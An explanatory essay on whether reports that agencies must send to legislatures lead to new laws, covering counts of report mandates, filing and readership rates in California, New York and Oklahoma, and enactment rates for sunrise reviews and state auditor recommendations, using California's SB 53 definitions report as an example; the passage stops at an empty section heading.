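# Do Reports That Agencies Must Send to Legislatures Lead to New Laws?

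## What report mandates are and how a report could become a law

A report mandate is a legal provision that requires an agency to send a report to the legislature. In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) used an AI search tool on the statutes of all fifty U.S. states and found provisions that appear to require 47,305 reports. They counted another 8,652 requirements in federal law. Some mandates ask the agency to recommend changes to the law. How often do legislatures then make those changes, and does the design of the mandate affect how likely they are to do so?

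The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to report by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions that determine which AI developers the law covers. One definition depends on the computing power used to train a model and another on a company's annual revenue, so both could become outdated quickly. The department can only recommend changes, and making them would take a new law.

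An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. One of the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns replaced this power with the annual report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Whether the law keeps up with the technology therefore depends partly on whether a report can lead to a new law.

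California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will put similar duties on large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

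### Types of mandate

The Congressional Research Service searched the laws Congress passed in 2017 and 2018 and identified more than 3,000 new reporting requirements (*Congressionally Mandated Reports*, 2020). Most specified what the report must contain, who must submit it, who receives it, when it is due and whether it must be repeated. The requirements varied widely in purpose and burden.

Some mandates require only a notification, in which an official tells the legislature about a particular decision shortly before or after making it. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, for example, Congress let the Secretary of the Navy waive a limit on how long a ship may stay deployed overseas. To use the waiver, the Secretary must tell the defense committees in writing when the deployment should end and why it is being extended.

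A recurring report is due at regular intervals, usually every year, and typically describes what an agency did or counted. Ho and colleagues give the example of Maryland's Department of Agriculture, which must report annually on the animal manure that farms with nutrient management plans produce and use.

A study-and-recommend mandate requires the agency to say whether and how the law should change. Congress used one in the same defense act when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that had to review advances in the field and send its findings and recommendations to Congress and the President.

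These categories overlap. California's report on the SB 53 definitions, for example, is both recurring and study-and-recommend. The categories also leave some things out, such as plans, which the Congressional Research Service puts in a category of their own. One such plan was for upgrading the computer system that handles education claims, which the Department of Veterans Affairs had 180 days to write.

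Only a study-and-recommend mandate requires advice on new law, but a plain activity report can also lead to a new law. In *Congressional Reporting Requirements*, a 2005 law review comment, Pray argued that bare facts are most useful when they are enough to show whether a law is working or needs changing. Pray added that a committee or member can use the same facts to score a partisan point against an agency.

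### Why legislatures ask for reports

According to Ho and colleagues, legislators usually justify reports by saying that they need to check that the executive branch is carrying out the laws they passed, or that they need expert information to write better ones. The need for expert information is especially strong in the states, where the average legislator has one-eighth as many staff as the average member of Congress. The Congressional Research Service lists more purposes, including evaluating whether programs work and making an agency pay attention to a problem it would otherwise put off.

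A report written for monitoring can serve its purpose without leading to a new law, so not every report should be judged by whether a bill followed. If legislators are satisfied from Maryland's manure report that farms are following their plans, they have no need to pass a new law.

A legislator may also mandate a report because they have no coalition for a substantive law. David Chiu, a former California state legislator, described this strategy to Ho and colleagues. Lee Hamilton, who chaired a 1988 House commission on unnecessary foreign aid reports, said much the same about Congress. Pray quotes him describing report mandates as "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member without the votes.

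Both remarks come from people with direct experience, but neither person gives a count of how many mandates began this way. Chiu also has a position in the debate, having proposed an ordinance as San Francisco's City Attorney to delete or merge 174 of the city's required reports. In *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), Chiu's office announced the proposal jointly with the Stanford laboratory that produced the Ho study. But the Congressional Research Service, which has no such stake, describes a milder version of the same bargain, in which members who disagree about giving the executive a new power may agree to grant it and require reports on its use.

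SB 53 fits this pattern only in part. The bill had passed the Senate 37 to 0, so its sponsors did not obviously lack votes in the legislature. But business groups opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 became law with a report on definitions in place of one contested power.

If Chiu is right about even a sizable minority of mandates, their reports start at a disadvantage, because the votes that were missing when the legislature ordered a report may still be missing when it arrives. New evidence or an election could change that. But Ho and colleagues point out that the members who cared about an issue eventually leave, and then no one in the legislature promotes the report.

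### The steps from mandate to law

For an agency's recommendation to become law, several things normally have to happen in order. First, the agency has to find the staff to write the report. One Maryland official told Ho and colleagues that completing an overdue report would take another full-time data employee, whom the agency had no money to hire. The agency must then file the report with the office that keeps the official record, which in California is the Office of Legislative Counsel. A copy has to reach the receiving committee, which is the one the statute names, and somebody there with influence over the agenda has to read it.

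The committee may then hold a hearing. A House subcommittee held one in May 2003, after the State Department sent Congress a report that the Sudan Peace Act required. For a recommendation to become law, a member has to turn it into a bill, both chambers have to pass the bill, and the governor or president has to sign it (or the legislature has to override a veto).

Even if each step is fairly likely, multiplying the probabilities gives a small chance that all of them happen. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier steps did.

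| Step | Invented probability | Reports remaining out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency writes the report | 0.90 | 900 |
| Agency files it | 0.85 | 765 |
| Report reaches the receiving committee | 0.95 | 727 |
| Someone with influence reads it | 0.50 | 363 |
| Committee holds a hearing | 0.40 | 145 |
| A member drafts a bill | 0.50 | 73 |
| Legislature enacts the bill | 0.30 | 22 |

The overall chance is the product of the seven numbers, about 2.2%, or 22 laws per 1,000 reports. If the first three steps were certain, so that agencies wrote, filed and delivered every report, the total would rise to 30. Doubling the chance of a hearing instead, with the rest of the table unchanged, would raise it to 44. Under these made-up numbers, better compliance by agencies helps, but most of the losses happen after the report arrives.

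A single cause can also make several steps more likely. A committee chair who wants a law will probably read the report, schedule the hearing and look for a sponsor. If such a chair raised the last four probabilities to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the total would be about 147 per 1,000, nearly seven times the original figure.

Repetition should make an annual report like California's more likely to lead to a law eventually. If the chance were 2.2% each year and the years were independent, the chance of at least one law in ten years would be about 20%. But the years probably aren't independent, since whatever blocked the recommendation one year is likely to be there the next.

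Legislatures do not always follow this chain in order. A member can introduce a bill before the agency has finished its report, or act on a newspaper story about a report that no one on the committee opened. The chain is most useful for identifying which step a feature of a mandate might affect. For instance, a deadline affects the writing and filing of the report, while a requirement to hold a hearing affects a much later step.

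### Why the effect is hard to measure

The most obvious measure is the enactment rate, the share of recommendations to the legislature that become law within a stated time, but it can include recommendations that would have become law without a report. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that legislatures enact 30 of every 100 recommendations, and that 25 of those would have become law without any report. The reports caused five laws, but the enactment rate would still be 30% if they had caused all 30. Nobody can observe what the same legislature would have done without the report.

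SB 53 is an example of how hard it is to judge how much credit a report deserves for a law. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement that report's recommendations. The governor ordered the report, so it did not come from a statutory mandate, but the problem of credit is the same. The report deserves some but not all of the credit for SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener had already carried SB 1047 before the experts wrote anything, but SB 53 was much narrower, concentrated on transparency as the experts' work had suggested, and got the governor's signature. I can only speculate about how much the report contributed to the signature and how much the narrowing did.

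Comparing issues with and without reports can understate or overstate the effect of reports, depending on how legislatures choose report topics. If legislatures order reports mainly on issues where the votes are missing, as Chiu's remark implies, few laws will follow and reports will look less effective than they are. Reports will look more effective than they are if legislatures order them on subjects where they already plan to legislate, because many laws will follow anyway. A simple comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

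Some reports are useful without leading to a new law, so a count of new laws would also miss them. An agency's evidence may persuade a committee to drop a bad bill, for example, or California's Department of Technology might study the definitions in SB 53 and correctly advise the legislature to leave them alone.

Finally, a report can change what an agency does without any new law. The Congressional Research Service notes that a duty to notify Congress may discourage officials from doing things that could provoke legislation. Feinstein concluded in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave. That finding covers hearings and investigations as well as reports, so it is only indirect evidence for the effect of reports alone.

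### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, offer a well-known theory of when legislators will pay attention to this kind of information. They compare two ways of supervising agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators routinely check what agencies are doing, even if no one has complained. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for citizens and interest groups to report problems, then respond. Patrols take a lot of time and mostly find nothing eventful, so a legislator with limited time will rationally prefer alarms.

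Elections also give members a reason to wait for alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's argument that voters give members little reward for the time and effort they spend on oversight, whereas responding to an alarm can make headlines.

A routine annual report is a form of patrol, because someone has to read it without knowing whether it contains anything important. The theory predicts that legislators will neglect most such reports, except those that an outside group has a reason to publicize. A report becomes part of an alarm if, for example, a trade association finds a damaging figure deep in the text and takes it to a committee chair.

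Notifications are a partial exception, because they arrive at a specific time and concern a specific decision. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) relies on this difference in proposing that legislators be notified when a state deploys such systems. Legislators would have a limited duty to respond to a dated notice instead of an open-ended duty to look for information.

The theory describes a preference, and legislators still do some patrolling. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite research finding that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. They also note that chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, which gives chairs a reason to take up a report those people care about. This suggests that legislators are most likely to act on California's report on the SB 53 definitions in a year when a developer or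 advocacy group has already complained about the definitions, or a serious incident has prompted complaints about them.

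## How many required reports are filed, and who reads them

California's statutes already require about 3,800 reports, and the annual report on the SB 53 definitions is one more. Before it can lead to a bill, an agency has to file it and someone in the legislature has to read it. Records of which reports were filed are often poor, and there is usually no record of who read them, so the evidence about readers is indirect.

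### Counting mandates in fifty states

Legislatures scatter report mandates through thousands of unrelated laws, which makes them hard to count. Ho and colleagues produced the first count covering every state. They collected the states' statutory codes, more than 500 million words, and used keywords such as "submit," "report" and "study" to pick out passages that might contain a mandate. A language model then checked whether each passage required a state executive agency to send a substantial written report to the legislature, another part of the state executive or the public.

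The model had to use context as well as keywords. A Kentucky statute, for instance, orders the director of an audit office to "report to the secretary," which only means the secretary is the director's boss. An Iowa law requires school districts to report on their reading programs, but it didn't count either because school districts are local bodies. The 47,305 reports came from 41,925 provisions. Environment, health and government oversight accounted for 45% of the reports.

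To see how many real mandates the search missed, the researchers compared its California results with the list of reports that the state's Office of Legislative Counsel keeps online. In August 2025, the list held 2,124 reports from the statutory codes. They set aside 77 whose sections were missing from their copy of the code and 216 from senders outside the study, such as courts and local governments. Of the remaining 1,831, the keywords missed 27 and the model rejected 115. Even if all 142 were mistakes, the search found 92% of the reports.

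This check can't measure how many of the 47,305 results are false positives, because the California list is incomplete and a result missing from it may still be a real mandate. The researchers also read 200 passages from five other states by hand and found that one of the 15 reports the search had identified in them was a false positive. That is reassuring, but 15 is a very small sample.

The definition of a report probably affects the count more than either kind of error. When the researchers loosened it to include routine data submissions and more local bodies, the search found 97% of the reports on California's list but also returned more than 14,000 results for that state. Officials who reviewed early lists thought they included too much. The national total is best treated as a rough estimate based on one reasonable definition.

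Mandates also outnumber documents. California's housing department publishes a 163-page annual report that satisfies its own mandate and 23 others. The search returned nearly all of these mandates separately.

California had fewer than ten report mandates in 1940, about 250 in 1985 and about 700 in 2000. It now has more than five times as many as in 2000, and lawmakers added more than 350 in 2024. These figures come from dating the mandates in the current code, which leaves out any that the legislature has repealed. Older mandates have had more time to be repealed, so the real growth was probably somewhat slower. Still, new mandates per state employee rose by an estimated 8.5% a year between 2005 and 2017, which suggests that agencies' workloads grew faster than their staff.

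States that lean more Democratic tend to have more reporting mandates, even after adjusting for the size of the state workforce, but partisanship explains only 1.4% of the variation between states. Republican states also have many mandates, and a larger share of theirs cover budgets, education and government oversight.

### How many reports are missing in California

Ho and colleagues also used the Legislative Counsel's list to estimate how many reports agencies never file. They matched the list to their search results, which gave them 797 recurring reports whose mandates had started by August 2025. The list showed no filing date for 270 of these. The researchers excluded 31 of the 270 because the legislature had created or amended them in 2024 or later, so the first report might not have been due yet. That left 239 reports with no filing date, or 30% of the 797.

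The estimate is lenient to agencies in some ways. The researchers subtracted the 31 recent mandates from the numerator but not the denominator. Subtracting them from both would give 31%. More importantly, they counted one filing at any time as compliance, so an annual report that an agency filed only once, ten years ago, would not be among the 239. But the list may omit reports that agencies sent straight to a legislator, which would make agencies look worse than they are.

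CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization that covers California, used the same list and found in February 2024 that more than 70% of the 1,118 reports due from agencies the previous year were missing. About half of the reports that were filed were late, so at most around 15% of the total came on time.

CalMatters' *Most reports ordered by California’s Legislature this year are shown as missing* (December 2024) found worse results ten months later. Agencies had filed 138 of the 867 reports due between January 1 and December 9. The filing rate, meaning the share of reports due in a period that reached the legislature's official repository, was therefore 16%. Agencies filed 68 of the 138 late and 70 on time, so about 8% of the reports due were filed on time.

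Some of the missing reports were only days or weeks overdue when the reporters counted. More would have come in later, so the share of that year's reports that agencies never filed was lower than 84%.

### Why 30%, 70% and 84% can all be right

The Stanford estimate covers reports that agencies have never filed, while the CalMatters counts cover reports that agencies did not file for a particular year. An annual report that an agency files only occasionally will usually count as missing in the CalMatters counts but not in the Stanford estimate.

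As a hypothetical example, suppose agencies must file 100 different reports every year. They never file 30 of them, and they file each of the other 70 about one year in four. In any single year, 17 or 18 reports arrive and about 82% are missing. Over ten years, agencies file nearly all of those 70 at least once, so the share never filed is close to 30%.

The counts also cover different kinds of reports. Ho and colleagues looked only at recurring reports, because the Legislative Counsel removes one-time reports from the list a year after they were first due, even if they came in late. CalMatters counted every entry the list showed as due, and about 230 entries in its first count were for reports required from several agencies.

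All three figures share a weakness, because a report can exist without appearing in the repository. State law requires agencies to send a printed copy to the Secretary of the Senate, an electronic copy to the Chief Clerk of the Assembly and another copy to the Legislative Counsel. An agency that forgets to send the Legislative Counsel's copy appears not to have filed the report at all. Some agencies told CalMatters that this had happened to them, but nobody knows how often it happens.

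In the previous section's invented table, 765 of every 1,000 reports reach the official record. California's filing rate of 16% would make filing a much bigger obstacle. However, the share of reports that reach a legislator by some route is probably higher than 16%. According to CalMatters, some lawmakers and their staff rarely use the website because it is so unreliable. Instead, they get reports through their policy committees, ask agencies directly, or turn to the Legislative Analyst's Office and the state auditor.

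Those routes can also fail. In 2016 the legislature exempted some agricultural vehicles from inspection and told the California Highway Patrol to report on the effects by January 1, 2022. The Highway Patrol finished its report in October 2021 but did not release it to legislators until August 2022, one day after they had passed a bill by Assemblymember Tom Lackey to renew the exemption.

Lackey told CalMatters that the report could have changed the bill, and he expected to have to return to the subject a third time. The Highway Patrol completed the report more than two months early, so it would count as a success in a tally of finished reports, even though it had no influence on the bill.

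### New York and Oklahoma

New York's evidence is about studies that the legislature ordered, so it is closer to the study-and-recommend mandates that matter most here. In 2021, a bill to review these studies failed to get a vote. Senator James Skoufis, then chair of the Senate's investigations committee, decided to have staff do the review anyway, according to The Capitol Pressroom's *Skoufis plans to study New York’s studies* (2021).

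The New York State Senate's *Investigations & Government Operations Committee Releases 'Report on Reports'* (2021) looked at 63 studies and found that agencies had never completed or submitted 26 of them, or 41%. Agencies gave a justification the committee considered valid for five of the missing studies, which leaves 21 of the 63, or one third, unexcused.

As in California, these figures include both studies that agencies never finished and studies they finished but didn't deliver. The committee often couldn't tell which law had required a study, or whether it was on time, because agencies had left out the statute or the date. The New York State Senate also had no central process for acknowledging the reports it received.

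In Oklahoma, evaluators working for the legislature tried to measure compliance with reporting mandates and concluded that they couldn't. The Legislative Office of Fiscal Transparency's *Agency Reports to the Legislature* (2025) identified 510 mandates in the state's statutes, 453 active and 57 obsolete. A 2008 law created a central online system for filing the reports. Between April 2024 and March 2025, nine agencies used it to file a total of 28 reports.

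The filing rate of about 6% that comes from dividing 28 by 453 means very little, because most agencies email their reports to legislators or staff, who keep no common index. The evaluators found that the easiest way to locate a report was usually to ask the agency that wrote it, but some agencies had no record of past reports.

The evaluators could still check a few mandates closely. One requires every agency that provides public benefits to report each year on how it verifies that applicants are lawfully present in the United States. Of the 29 agencies that said the requirement applied to them, 3 confirmed sending a report in the past year, 15 said they had not, and 11 didn't know.

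Several other agencies were unsure whether the mandate covered them. The statute uses the federal definition of a public benefit, which includes professional licenses as well as welfare payments. The Fire Marshal's office, for example, licenses people who work on fire extinguishers and could not say whether it had to file a report.

The evaluators also checked 18 regular reports owed to their own office or to the Legislative Service Bureau, another office of the legislature. Six arrived in 2023 and five in 2024. The Legislative Office of Fiscal Transparency presented these results as compliance rates of 33% and 28%, alongside 10% for the public benefits report. None of the three rates comes from a random sample, so they can't be generalized to the whole state. But they strongly suggest that Oklahoma has problems beyond a neglected website.

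| Place and period | What the count covers | Share missing | Meaning of "missing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, up to August 2025 | 797 recurring reports | 30% | No filing on record in any year |
| California, February 2023 to February 2024 | 1,118 reports due | Over 70% | Not in the repository |
| California, January to early December 2024 | 867 reports due | 84% | Not in the repository |
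| New York, 2021 review | 63 studies | 41% | Never completed or submitted |
| Oklahoma, 2025 survey | One report owed by 29 agencies | 90% | Agency did not confirm sending it |
| Oklahoma, 2024 | 18 reports owed to two legislative offices | 72% | Office did not receive it |

Other states keep better records. The Oklahoma evaluators found 23 states with an official webpage for tracking and storing reports. Utah's page shows which reports are overdue, and Colorado's links each report to earlier editions and to the statute that requires it. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing filing rates in states like these, where a blank entry more likely means there is no report.

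### Why agencies don't file

Oklahoma agencies that hadn't filed a required report most often said they didn't know about the requirement. Nine agencies gave this explanation for not filing the public benefits report, and two mentioned recent changes of staff. The statutes requiring a report to one of the two legislative offices were 34 years old on average, and the state had merged and renamed many of its agencies in that time.

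Some agencies knew about a mandate and decided that it no longer applied. Oklahoma's Office of Juvenile Affairs stopped evaluating gang prevention programs because the state had not funded any since 2010. The Department of Commerce, by contrast, kept filing reports to say that two of its rebate programs had paid out nothing. The evaluators preferred Commerce's approach, since a legislator can't tell whether an agency skipped a missing report deliberately or forgot it.

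Staff shortages also delay reports. A California law from 2016 requires the Secretary of State to report within six months on elections in counties that use a particular voting model. The reports on the 2020 election did not appear until 2022, and a deputy told a Senate committee that the office did not have enough staff.

Agencies that fail to file also face few consequences. Oklahoma's evaluators found no statute that set a penalty for missing a report and no office with the authority to enforce the mandates. When the Legislative Service Bureau emailed agencies about the reports they owed, most said they hadn't known about them. The bureau still received only five of the 18 reports the following year.

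### What reports cost to write

Legislators seldom see an estimate of what a report will cost before they vote to require it. Ho and colleagues give the example of a 1998 Maryland law on water quality. The official analysis of the bill's costs covered staff for testing water and advising farmers, but not how the agriculture department would produce the annual report the bill also required.

The researchers asked agencies in Maryland and California to estimate the resources used for individual reports. In four Maryland agencies, staff time ranged from a few hours to 1,040 hours a year. In California's Government Operations Agency, it ranged from 10 to 3,500 hours, and the cost ranged from $102 to $871,700. Another California report takes between 9,571 and 14,291 hours, or about five to seven people working full time for a year.

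The researchers had to estimate the federal government's costs from 1980s data. Recurring reports cost an average of $73,000 each in 1986, or about $204,000 in 2024 dollars. At that average, the 4,638 recurring reports they found in federal law would cost $946 million a year. If the cost per report had also risen 2% a year after inflation since 1986, the total would be about $2 billion.

These totals depend heavily on the starting point. Figures for 1980 give only $487 million after the same adjustment for inflation. The paper describes its estimates as rough, so they are best used as evidence that the cost is probably hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

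### Who reads the reports that arrive

Maryland's legislative library cataloged 1,503 reports for fiscal year 2023, totaling about 41,871 pages. Ho and colleagues assumed 300 words per page and estimated that one person would need between 140 and 558 hours to go through them all. That is 3.5 to 14 weeks of full-time work, compared with a 13-week legislative session.

The estimate assumes very fast reading. At 300 words per page, the catalog contains about 12.6 million words. Finishing it in 558 hours requires reading 375 words a minute, and finishing in 140 hours requires almost 1,500, which is skimming. The researchers cite a 2019 review by psychologist Marc Brysbaert, which found that adults read non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute. At that speed, the catalog would take around 880 hours, or 22 weeks.

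But no legislator has to read every report. If Maryland's 188 legislators divided the catalog evenly, each would have about 223 pages a year, which would take under five hours to read at an ordinary speed. They also have staff to help. The median report was ten pages long, which a typical reader could finish in about 13 minutes.

So a lack of time alone can't explain why a particular report goes unread. More likely, members don't know in advance which of the 1,503 reports is worth their 13 minutes. McCubbins and Schwartz described this difficulty with police-patrol oversight, and it gets worse as the number of reports grows.

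Download counts indicate readership more directly, and they vary widely. Each issue of California's quarterly report on jet fuel takes 22 hours and $2,251 to produce, and people download the report five times a year. The state's annual information technology plan costs about $871,700, but people downloaded it more than 31,000 times between January and August 2025. That comes to roughly $1,800 per download for the jet fuel report and $28 for the technology plan.

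Downloads measure public interest better than legislative attention, and neither figure shows how many legislators read the report. A committee may have received the jet fuel report by email, in which case nobody there needed to download it. Companies hoping to sell software to the state might account for many downloads of the technology plan.

Agency staff often don't know who reads their reports. Employees at one Maryland agency told researchers they were "not quite sure if anyone utilizes the report for policy purposes." The Federal Reserve still reports to Congress every year on a program for presidential dollar coins that ended in 2012, and it wrote in its 2024 report that it had received no questions on the subject.

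An error in San Francisco suggests that some reports have few careful readers. The Planning Department's April 2023 housing balance report overstated evictions by roughly 1,600 units, or 40%. According to Ho and colleagues, no one noticed, and the department suspects that many of its reports have very few readers.

Evictions are contentious in San Francisco, so one might expect somebody to check the figure. But this is a single case from a city government, and people can read a report without recalculating its totals, especially if they have no other source to compare it with.

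When the researchers asked four Maryland agencies which of their reports the state should eliminate or merge, staff named nearly 20%. Some of these duplicated federal reports, and one covered a heating oil tank program that had closed. Agencies have an interest in reducing their work, yet they didn't name the other four fifths. They may have thought those reports were useful, or they may have been reluctant to criticize something the legislature had asked for.

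### Earlier evidence from Congress

Congress had many of the same problems more than forty years ago. The General Accounting Office (now called the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 2,680 report mandates in fiscal year 1980. Agencies produced about 4,000 reports in response and estimated the cost at more than $80 million. These figures come from the office's 1981 report, *Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements*.

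GAO compared the due dates and arrival dates of 1,132 reports from fiscal year 1979. 22% arrived within 30 days of the due date. Another 11% were 31 to 90 days late, 17% were 91 to 180 days late, and half were more than 180 days late. GAO attributed some of the delay to Congress, which had written due dates such as "from time to time" into the mandates.

The auditors also found that nobody could give Congress a complete list of the reports agencies had to send it. The Clerk of the House listed reports addressed to the Speaker, but some reports went straight to committees, and neither chamber's central office recorded those. The Senate recorded the reports it received but had no list of those due. No office followed up systematically on late reports or asked committees whether they found the reports useful.

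A 2022 law requires federal agencies to post their mandated reports on a public website. Ho and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript by Lindsey Gailmard and Daniel Ho suggesting that fewer than 10% of the required reports have appeared there. As with California's filing rate, the missing reports probably include some that agencies never wrote and others that they sent to Congress but did not post.

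The reports also seem to have few readers in Congress, although most of the evidence is anecdotal. A congressional employee told the Washington Post that the office used reports as doorstops. The newspaper also asked the seven committees that still received one old report whether it was useful, and none said yes. Congress borrows employees from agencies to help it read the reports it has ordered.

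### How much do missing and unread reports matter?

The Stanford researchers want states to reduce the number of mandates and have written a model law whose provisions include an expiry date for new ones. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* describes their work as helping governments clean up obsolete provisions. Their evidence of waste is substantial, but there are several reasons not to conclude that most reports are useless.

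Some legislators do read these reports. Maryland officials identified several that particular members followed with great interest. One official called a review of individual cases by staff from different fields "invaluable." Another said the state forest service uses its report to set goals and to help it qualify for federal money. A legislature that abolished every report with few readers could lose some of these.

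A small audience may also be enough if it includes journalists or advocacy groups who will alert legislators to problems. Maryland's annual reports on maternal deaths and youth reoffending have obvious audiences of this kind.

Ho and colleagues accept that such groups need government data, but doubt that they need thousands of written reports to get it. For numerical information, Ho and colleagues would often prefer a public database. That seems right for data such as a count of licenses, but it is less convincing for a study-and-recommend mandate, because a table of numbers would not contain the agency's judgment.

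Another defense is that agencies skip the reports that nobody needs. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told CalMatters that agencies can prioritize a report when legislative staff say they need it urgently. The governor's office repeated this point in Governing's *Most Reports Ordered by Legislature Go Missing* and offered to work with the legislature on simplifying the mandates. If agencies worked this way, legislators could get most of what they wanted even with a filing rate of 16%.

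Ho and colleagues also argue that if the missing reports were essential to oversight, legislators would have pressed agencies hard enough to raise the filing rate, and in California they have not. This is some evidence that many of the reports have little value to the legislators who ordered them. It is weaker evidence about any single report, because legislators may not have complained only because they forgot about it.

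Some agencies' priorities also clearly did not match the legislature's needs. Lackey wanted the Highway Patrol's report before the vote on the agricultural vehicles bill. California's Legislative Analyst's Office complained in 2023 that agencies had missed their deadlines for reporting on wildfire prevention money, which made the information much less useful for decisions. The Oklahoma agencies that had never heard of their mandates could not have chosen to give those reports low priority.

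My guess is that agencies deliberately skipped many of the missing reports to put more important ones first, and simply neglected many of the others, but I can't tell from these sources which reports were which. One way to test this would be to ask legislators which reports they need most, then compare the filing rate for those with the rate for the rest.

Knowing which reports were filed and read does not show whether they led to laws. GAO said in 1981 that it had not tried to assess how Congress used the reports or how they affected legislation. None of the state counts tracks whether an agency's recommendation became a bill and received a vote. A committee can read a report closely and reject its advice, and a legislature can pass a law on the same subject without having seen the report, as happened with the agricultural vehicles bill.

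## How often recommendations to legislatures are enacted

The research closest to this question is "Study and Recommend," a 1976 research note by the political scientist John Johannes on report mandates as a way for Congress to start legislation. The Congressional Research Service cites the note as a source for its own categories of reports, but does not cite an enactment rate from it that could be compared with newer figures.

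Mullen's *Congressional Reporting* (2006), a dissertation that used interviews and the databases of the House Clerk and the Senate Secretary, suggests why current figures are so hard to find. Mullen found little evidence that anyone managed report mandates systematically enough for them to achieve their purpose. The most serious gap was that Congress and the agencies had no regular process for discussing the reports, so nobody had much reason to record what became of the recommendations.

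Better data exist for some related kinds of advice: reviews of proposed occupational licenses, auditors' recommendations to legislatures, and national security commissions' proposals. Success rates range from about 25% to nearly 80%, but much of that variation comes from different definitions of success.

### Reviews of proposed licenses

Some states conduct a sunrise review before they license a new occupation. A government agency studies the licensing proposal and advises the legislature whether to adopt it. The agency typically asks whether the occupation has harmed anyone, whether the benefits of a license would outweigh its costs, and whether a less restrictive rule would protect the public equally well. This is close to a study-and-recommend mandate, except that the agency starts with a specific law that someone has already proposed.

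The Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses?* (2022) covers 494 reviews in 15 states between 1985 and 2017. Occupational and professional associations initiated at least 83% of them, and consumer advocates initiated 4%. Reviewers declined to recommend a license in about 80% of reviews and advised against any new regulation in 54%.

Legislatures usually followed advice against licensing. Of 273 licenses that reviewers had not recommended, legislatures had declined to enact 189 by 2018, which is 69%. (The study's headline figure is 65%, which doesn't match these counts.)

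This differs from an enactment rate. A legislature can follow advice against a license by doing nothing, and most bills fail whether or not an agency has reviewed them. The Institute for Justice acknowledges that measuring the effect of sunrise reviews would require a comparison with states that don't have them. The institute has a stake in the answer because it represents people in lawsuits against licensing and similar rules.

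A legislature may enact what reviewers recommend without being influenced by their advice. Arizona's reviewers recommended new licenses in 61% of reviews, compared with 8% in Colorado, and Arizona's legislature enacted licensing after 64% of reviews. Reviewers and legislators there may both have favored licensing already.

In the other 84 cases, legislatures created a license that reviewers had not recommended, on average eight years after the review. This delay is probably the most useful finding for report mandates. Some states reviewed the same occupation as many as five times. Legislatures had only a year to overrule a review from 2017, so they will probably create some of the 189 rejected licenses eventually.

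Something similar could happen to the definitions in SB 53. If California's Department of Technology recommends keeping them, the legislature can follow that advice by doing nothing. But a company or advocacy group that wants different definitions can ask for them every year, long after legislators have forgotten the report.

### The California State Auditor

Advice that requires a new law is followed much less often in California. The State Auditor audits agencies and programs when legislators request it or a statute requires it. The auditor addresses some recommendations to the agency and others to the legislature.

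For CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings*, reporters collected a decade of audit recommendations to the legislature and matched them to bills. Lawmakers had failed to enact roughly three out of four, leaving more than 300 outstanding. This implies a total of around 400 recommendations, of which about 100 became law.

Legislators or staff drafted or introduced more than 60 bills based on audits, but the bills later died. Some ran into disagreements within the legislature or resistance from state agencies. Others stayed in a committee or on the suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs, and never got a public vote. Governor Newsom vetoed at least a dozen more, arguing in several cases that the extra oversight was unnecessary or the change too expensive.

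Together these come to a little over 70 failed bills, while more than 300 recommendations never became law. If each bill carried one recommendation, about three quarters of those recommendations were never put into a bill. The real share could be lower, because one bill can carry several recommendations. Still, far more recommendations seem to have failed for lack of a bill than because of a veto.

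The 25% rate mixes old recommendations with new ones that legislators have had little time to consider. Some of the outstanding recommendations will become law later, so the eventual rate for the whole group should be somewhat higher.

State agencies carry out a much larger share of the recommendations addressed to them than the legislature does. CBS News puts the agencies' rate at roughly three in four in one place and at more than 80% in another. A 2006 law requires the auditor to publish a yearly list of recommendations that agencies have not carried out after a year. Agencies must explain publicly why they haven't acted or when they will, but the legislature has no such duty.

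Public accountability may well help, as the reporters infer from this difference, but agencies also have an easier task. An agency head can often change a procedure by ordering staff to do it, whereas a recommendation to the legislature needs a sponsor, a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature. Comparing agencies' rates before and after 2006 would be a better test of the law.

California's previous auditor, Elaine Howle, voluntarily published an annual report on every unfinished recommendation to lawmakers. It named the policy committee responsible for each one and showed whether related bills had stalled, passed or been vetoed. The reports ended in 2022, after Howle retired and Governor Newsom appointed Grant Parks as auditor.

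The auditor's office told CBS that it stopped the reports to make better use of its resources, and that the recommendations were still on its website. But the site has no way to search for recommendations to the legislature. When the reporters searched it for public safety audits, they found four reports with two visible legislative recommendations, while dozens more were in reports the search missed. Nearly half of the current legislators are new, and many of the outstanding recommendations were made before they took office.

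It is unclear whether the list led to more laws. Howle was still publishing it for roughly the first half of the decade that CBS studied, but only one in four recommendations was enacted overall, which suggests the list was not enough to get most of them enacted. It could still have raised the rate from something lower, and comparing the rates before and after 2022 would help show whether it did.

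### One recommendation that became law

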